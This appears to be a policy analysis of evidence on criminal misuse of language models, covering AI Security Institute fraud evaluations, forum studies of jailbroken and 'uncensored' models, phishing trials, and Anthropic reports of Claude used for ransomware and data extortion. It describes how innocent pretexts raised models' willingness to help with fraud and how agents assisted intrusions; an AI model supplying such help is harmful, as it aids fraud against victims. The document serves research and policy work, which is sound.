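The UK government announced a criminal misuse team at the AI Security Institute in February 2025, before CETaS published its recommendations. The team works with the Home Office. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes this work as identifying where AI could help criminals most, testing models, analysing anonymised usage data and having experts play the part of criminals. The institute planned to cover images, audio, video and AI agents as well as text. In July 2025 it was still recruiting someone to lead the work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

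Its main published result on language models came in February 2026. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. Law enforcement and policy experts helped check that the scenarios were realistic. Each scenario had six stages, from planning and research on the victim to avoiding detection and reaching more people. The researchers asked the model two questions at each stage, all in one conversation. In one version the questions openly mentioned fraud, and in the other they had an innocent pretext, such as preparing a security presentation.

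The team used another language model, which it had compared with human experts, to grade 20,088 answers on two scales from 1 to 6. The first scale measured whether an answer contained material a criminal could use. On that scale, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 because they were refusals or generic information, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more, which required something ready to use. On the second scale, which measured whether an answer gave more than a basic web search would, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Mai and colleagues concluded that current models gave minimal practical help with complex crime.

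Europol claimed in 2023 that ChatGPT made crime "significantly easier" to understand than a search engine did. On that point the study's results are less reassuring than the headline, because nearly a third of the answers scored above the level of a basic search. But nobody in the study used a search engine. Experts graded the answers against what they thought a search would find, a weakness the researchers acknowledged. The researchers also recommended comparisons with human performance, which the tests lacked. The size of the advantage over searching is therefore still unknown.

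An innocent pretext raised scores considerably, by an average of 0.86 points for usable material and 1.2 for information. Instructions designed to jailbreak the whole conversation made almost no difference. For identity theft, the models refused nearly every openly criminal request but often answered when the same questions sounded like security research. The pretext mattered less for romance scams and CEO fraud, where the models were somewhat more likely to answer even openly criminal requests.

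The results support CETaS's concern about open-weight models. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning someone had retrained them to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers contained ready-to-use material. When asked for realistic backstories for fake dating profiles, one of them supplied them. The highest-scoring model on this measure was an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Larger or newer models did not generally score higher, so the results depended more on whether a model would answer than on how capable it was.

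The AI Security Institute went further in its summary for general readers, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, saying that the high-scoring answers came "almost entirely" from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures do not show this for the two uncensored models. They accounted for only two of the about 30 configurations tested, most of which varied the amount of reasoning. If each configuration received the same questions, those two produced roughly a quarter of the ready-to-use answers and a tenth of the high-scoring answers on information. The rest came from models that nobody had described as uncensored. The institute may have counted some of those as having weak safeguards, but it did not say which.

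Averages across 14 models also understate the help available to determined criminals, who can choose the most helpful model. They can also rephrase a question after a refusal, whereas the researchers fixed every question in advance. If about one answer in 18 is ready to use, someone who keeps trying has a good chance of getting one. The study covered complicated scams from beginning to end but did not test whether LLMs help people send more phishing messages, so it neither supports nor undermines the NCA's judgement on phishing.

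The findings are also becoming outdated quickly. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. Few answers scored 5 or 6, because those grades required working tools that could carry out tasks, and the researchers considered producing such tools beyond the models of the time. Current models can carry out long tasks on their own. The two uncensored models were small even by 2025 standards, so the study does not show how much a large, recent open-weight model could help a criminal if its safeguards were removed.

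## Where the assessments are disputed and what the evidence shows

Some researchers who study criminal forums think that warnings about AI go well beyond the evidence. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, argue that the security industry uses fear to sell its products, and that few people have studied how offenders actually use AI. They cite a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that claimed 80% of ransomware applications were AI-enabled. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, add that security companies have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major trend. They also think that a laboratory demonstration by well-funded experts is a poor guide to what ordinary criminals will adopt.

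Police assessments are open to the same objection, because Europol relied on security companies for its 2023 example of ChatGPT malware and its 2026 statement about malicious LLMs. Muncaster (2026) reported an example of the industry's figures in *Infosecurity Europe*. Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon told a conference that posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools had risen from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. She also said that sellers advertise through websites, forums and Telegram at once, so they can keep trading if one channel closes. One product can therefore produce many posts, so the rise may exaggerate the growth of the market.

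Police could reply that forums show only part of what investigators see. Hughes and colleagues concede that open forums reveal little about invitation-only groups, larger organisations or people who communicate privately. The Albanian investment fraud network, for example, had 450 employees and did not need advice from a forum. Dupont and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using data that included forums that vet their members. But although they criticise the threat intelligence industry, they relied for this data on Flare Systems, a company in that industry that employs one of the three researchers.

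Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI tools were transforming cybercrime, somebody would be selling tools or guides on the open forums, as criminals have done with earlier innovations. This is a good argument about products, but it is weaker for everyday use, because a fraudster who gets good e-mails from ChatGPT has nothing to sell and little reason to tell anyone.

### Newcomers or existing offenders

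Hughes and colleagues also conducted the largest study of whether LLMs turn unskilled people into offenders. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found 97,895 relevant threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found no significant evidence of beginners using malicious LLMs successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. People who could already program said ordinary chatbots saved them time, mostly on routine code and often for lawful jobs or hobbies. Experienced users warned that a beginner would not know which part of the code had failed or what to ask for next.

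The researchers also doubt that a lack of technical skill was keeping many people out of cybercrime. Beginners can already get ready-made scripts, some of them free, and a working script is more useful to them than a chatbot that might write one. Many also come to the forums for company and a shared identity, which they do not want from a chatbot.

The University of Edinburgh's headline, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, goes further than the paper. In a later sample running to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw forum users adopt Anthropic's model Claude on a large scale for coding, although they used it mainly for generic software and only skilled users got good results. Users also announced finished AI-assisted projects and then complained that they could not make money from them. Some may have got past the coding barrier but had no customers.

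At least one case supports the opposing view. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a person who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. The company judged that the seller could not have built the core components without the model. This shows that an LLM can make up for missing skill in a serious crime, but not how often that happens. Anthropic also had to infer the seller's ability.

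The forum evidence is thinnest on fraud, which is the main subject of the police warnings. Hughes and colleagues say their data offers little direct insight into fraud against companies and consumers, which they think more professional groups carry out elsewhere. The finding about code may also not apply to fraud, because a beginner who can't tell whether a program is sound can still judge whether an e-mail is convincing. The NCA's claim that LLMs are lowering barriers to entry could therefore be right about phishing even if it is wrong about hacking.

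### Malicious models or ordinary ones

Sceptics and security companies largely agree that criminals mostly use general-purpose models. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched nine fraud-related communities on the dark web forum Dread for 32 AI-related expressions. They found 968 matches for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and 109 for malicious ones such as WormGPT. These counts include mentions unrelated to committing a crime, and the search covered only five malicious models by name. Even so, a ratio of nearly nine to one would be surprising if malicious models were the main tool.

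Forum listings show a similar pattern. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models, examined 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that involved such models. Twenty promoted applications such as WormGPT. In the other 12, skilled users shared instructions for building a private alternative.

Many of the products on sale are resold access to mainstream models. Dupont and colleagues studied 163 conversations from 21 forums between January and July 2025. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, WormGPT accounted for 26% of the product mentions they found, and many sellers were reselling a mainstream model with a jailbreak attached. Forum users argued about quality and worried that the services were logging their activity. Hughes and colleagues report that people claiming to have developed one much-publicised product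 admitted in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". According to Muncaster, Kaiser told the conference that jailbroken and stolen accounts on legitimate services made up most of what was on offer in her market data, with prices starting at 10 cents.

Europol's tentative 2023 forecast that dark LLMs might become a key criminal business model therefore has little support so far. Its 2026 statement that criminals frequently rely on jailbroken public models has more support, although fraudsters whose requests look innocent don't need a jailbreak, and jailbreaking has become harder. Hughes and colleagues found that since late 2024 forum users have complained that jailbreaks are difficult to find and usually stop working within days. The researchers, who are critical of the AI industry, were surprised to conclude that safeguards hold back large-scale misuse by beginners.

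Changes in the volume of discussion are hard to interpret, because a decline can reflect either disappointment or success. Talk of malicious models has declined since early 2024, and Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign of disappointment. Talk of using AI to write articles automatically has also declined, but they suspect this is because the methods now work well enough that people no longer discuss them. Both readings may be correct, because the researchers looked at what users wrote as well as the number of posts.

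The same problem affects a result from Dread. Sundriyal and colleagues found 1,102 mentions of AI across nine communities, but only eight were in those devoted to exploiting banks and laundering money. They conclude that AI has barely affected these later stages of fraud. That may be true of laundering, where text matters less. But someone discussing a bank's security checks has no particular reason to mention that a chatbot wrote the e-mail to the victim.

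### Does model-written phishing deceive more people?

Controlled trials can provide more direct evidence than forums can. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers sent people phishing e-mails and recorded who clicked the link. Spear phishing is tailored to a particular person. The click rate was 12% for the control e-mails, 54% for e-mails by human experts, and 54% for e-mails that an AI system produced without human help. When a person could step in to improve the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

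The AI only matched the experts, but this still matters for crime because most fraudsters are not experts and cannot spend an hour on each potential victim. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on model-written phishing, models can produce personalised messages 96% faster than people can. If that means 96% less time, a message that takes a person 50 minutes would take a model two. A fraudster could then send tailored messages to people who were never worth the effort before.

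Other studies are less conclusive. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) was a pilot in which 25 participants indicated which text messages they would click on. They chose 28.0% of the messages by GPT-4 and 21.3% of those by novice student authors. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from 2.9 percentage points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's. The topic made a larger difference than who wrote the message, with participants choosing 38% of messages about jobs but only 19% of those about hobbies.

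In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated model-written e-mails as more realistic than a comparison set from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, by 4.17 to 3.77 on average. They were less suspicious of the more personalised e-mails. These responses are opinions rather than behaviour, a distinction that *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) stresses about its own survey of workplace phishing. People may be more careful in a survey than in a crowded inbox, or less careful because nothing is at stake.

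Of these four studies, only the 2024 trial recorded real clicks. It supports Europol's claim that LLMs can make phishing more convincing, at least where the alternative is a generic message. It cannot show how many more people lose money, because a victim who clicks must still enter a password or make a payment, and a bank may stop the payment.

### Agentic AI in real crimes

Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. The agent looked for weak points, collected passwords and helped break into networks. It also helped set the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. A person chose the crime and directed the campaign, so the crime was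 not autonomous, but the agent did far more than give advice.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude for espionage. The two sceptical teams disagree about how much this case shows. Dupont and colleagues call Anthropic's analysis thorough and note that the model's false results made the attackers less effective. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that suggested a high failure rate and point out that the hackers used the AI to coordinate common open-source tools rather than to invent new methods. The case is also weak evidence about ordinary criminals, who have less money and expertise than a state intelligence operation.

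Developers' reports have an advantage over forum research because a developer can read what a criminal asked the model to do and what it did in response. But the developer sees only its own customers and chooses which cases to publish. It also benefits from appearing vigilant, and perhaps from making its product appear powerful. Hughes and colleagues found almost no forum discussion before 2026 of using agents to run criminal businesses. They have since seen some, mostly about dull administrative work and managing bot accounts. Europol was therefore right that criminals have begun to use agentic systems, but these cases do not show agents committing crimes from start to finish without direction.

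AI models are now far more capable than the basic tools of 2023. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra starting access, and the network had no active defenders. In a real company, security staff might notice the intruder, disconnect the affected machines and cancel the stolen passwords, so the same attack might often fail. A criminal would also need access to such a model without its safeguards, and a way to make money from the break-in. The test is a serious warning about what could happen, but it doesn't measure the crime rate, which depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and what they gain.

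### How much crime results

Fraud reports from England, Wales and Northern Ireland in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, according to the City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud. Losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, partly because the average loss rose from about £6,200 to £10,000.

The higher average does not show that AI frauds became more damaging. The first year had only 193 reports, so three losses of £400,000 would have equalled that year's entire total. The average also depends on the type of fraud. Investment fraud made up the largest share of the AI reports, and its victims tend to lose a lot with or without AI. According to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), 34,673 people reported losing £879.8 million to it that year, or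 about £25,400 each, which is well above the average for the AI reports.

The AI cases are a small share of all reported fraud. FF News (2025) gave a UK total of 318,848 reports and about £2.3 billion in losses for 2024. The 2025–26 AI cases equal 0.3% of those reports and 0.4% of those losses. The periods and areas do not match exactly, but using a more recent total makes little difference. Detective Superintendent Carly Humphreys gave a figure of 100,861 crime reports for the first quarter of 2025–26. At that rate, there would be about 403,000 in a year, and the AI share would be 0.24%.

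The share is much higher in American figures. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the bureau's first annual report on internet crime to count AI separately. The totals in the table come from PPC Land. The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI-linked reports | 956 (2025–26) | 22,364 (2025) |
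| All reports | 318,848 (fraud, 2024) | 1,008,597 (internet crime, 2025) |
| AI share of reports | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| AI-linked losses | £9.6 million | $893 million |
| All reported losses | about £2.3 billion | $20.9 billion |
| AI share of losses | 0.4% | 4.3% |

Differences in recording probably explain the seven- to tenfold gap between the American and British figures. The FBI counted complaints that referred to AI, whereas the British figure covers reports in which the victim identified it as a factor. The two totals also cover different ranges of crime. American criminals are unlikely to use AI that much more than those who target Britain, particularly since many fraudsters work across borders.

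Both counts depend on what victims notice, and victims can rarely tell that a model wrote a message. The police figures could be the same even if LLMs had helped write the messages in a tenth of the 318,848 British fraud reports, or about 32,000 cases, which is more than 30 times the number in which victims identified AI.

The rise from 193 to 956, on the other hand, may overstate the growth. As people hear more about AI scams, they become more likely to suspect AI and mention it, sometimes wrongly. Police attributed part of a 29% rise in romance fraud reports in 2025 to greater awareness, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026). Report Fraud also replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, partway through the second year. If the new service asks victims different questions, that alone could change how many mention AI.

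The figures also combine language models with other kinds of generative AI. The City of London Police said victims of AI-linked investment fraud commonly described fake videos of public figures endorsing a scheme. Other victims believed criminals had cloned voices to get past telephone banking checks. The force also mentioned chatbots, but its announcement did not say how many reports involved them, so the 956 reports are not a count of crimes involving LLMs. A single case can involve several technologies. For example, a fake video may attract a victim and a chatbot may then answer their questions, but the victim is much more likely to remember the video.

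Even a perfect count of frauds involving LLMs would not show how many happened because of LLMs, since many of the fraudsters would otherwise have written their own messages. National fraud totals do not show this either. Reported fraud in the UK fell by 2% in 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use. Investment fraud reports then rose by 31% in 2025, an increase of about 8,200. Even if all 763 additional AI-linked reports had been investment frauds, they would account for less than a tenth of that rise. Phones and computers seized from suspects would be better evidence than victims' impressions, because chat histories can show whether a suspect used a model, what for, and whether they were already committing fraud without one.
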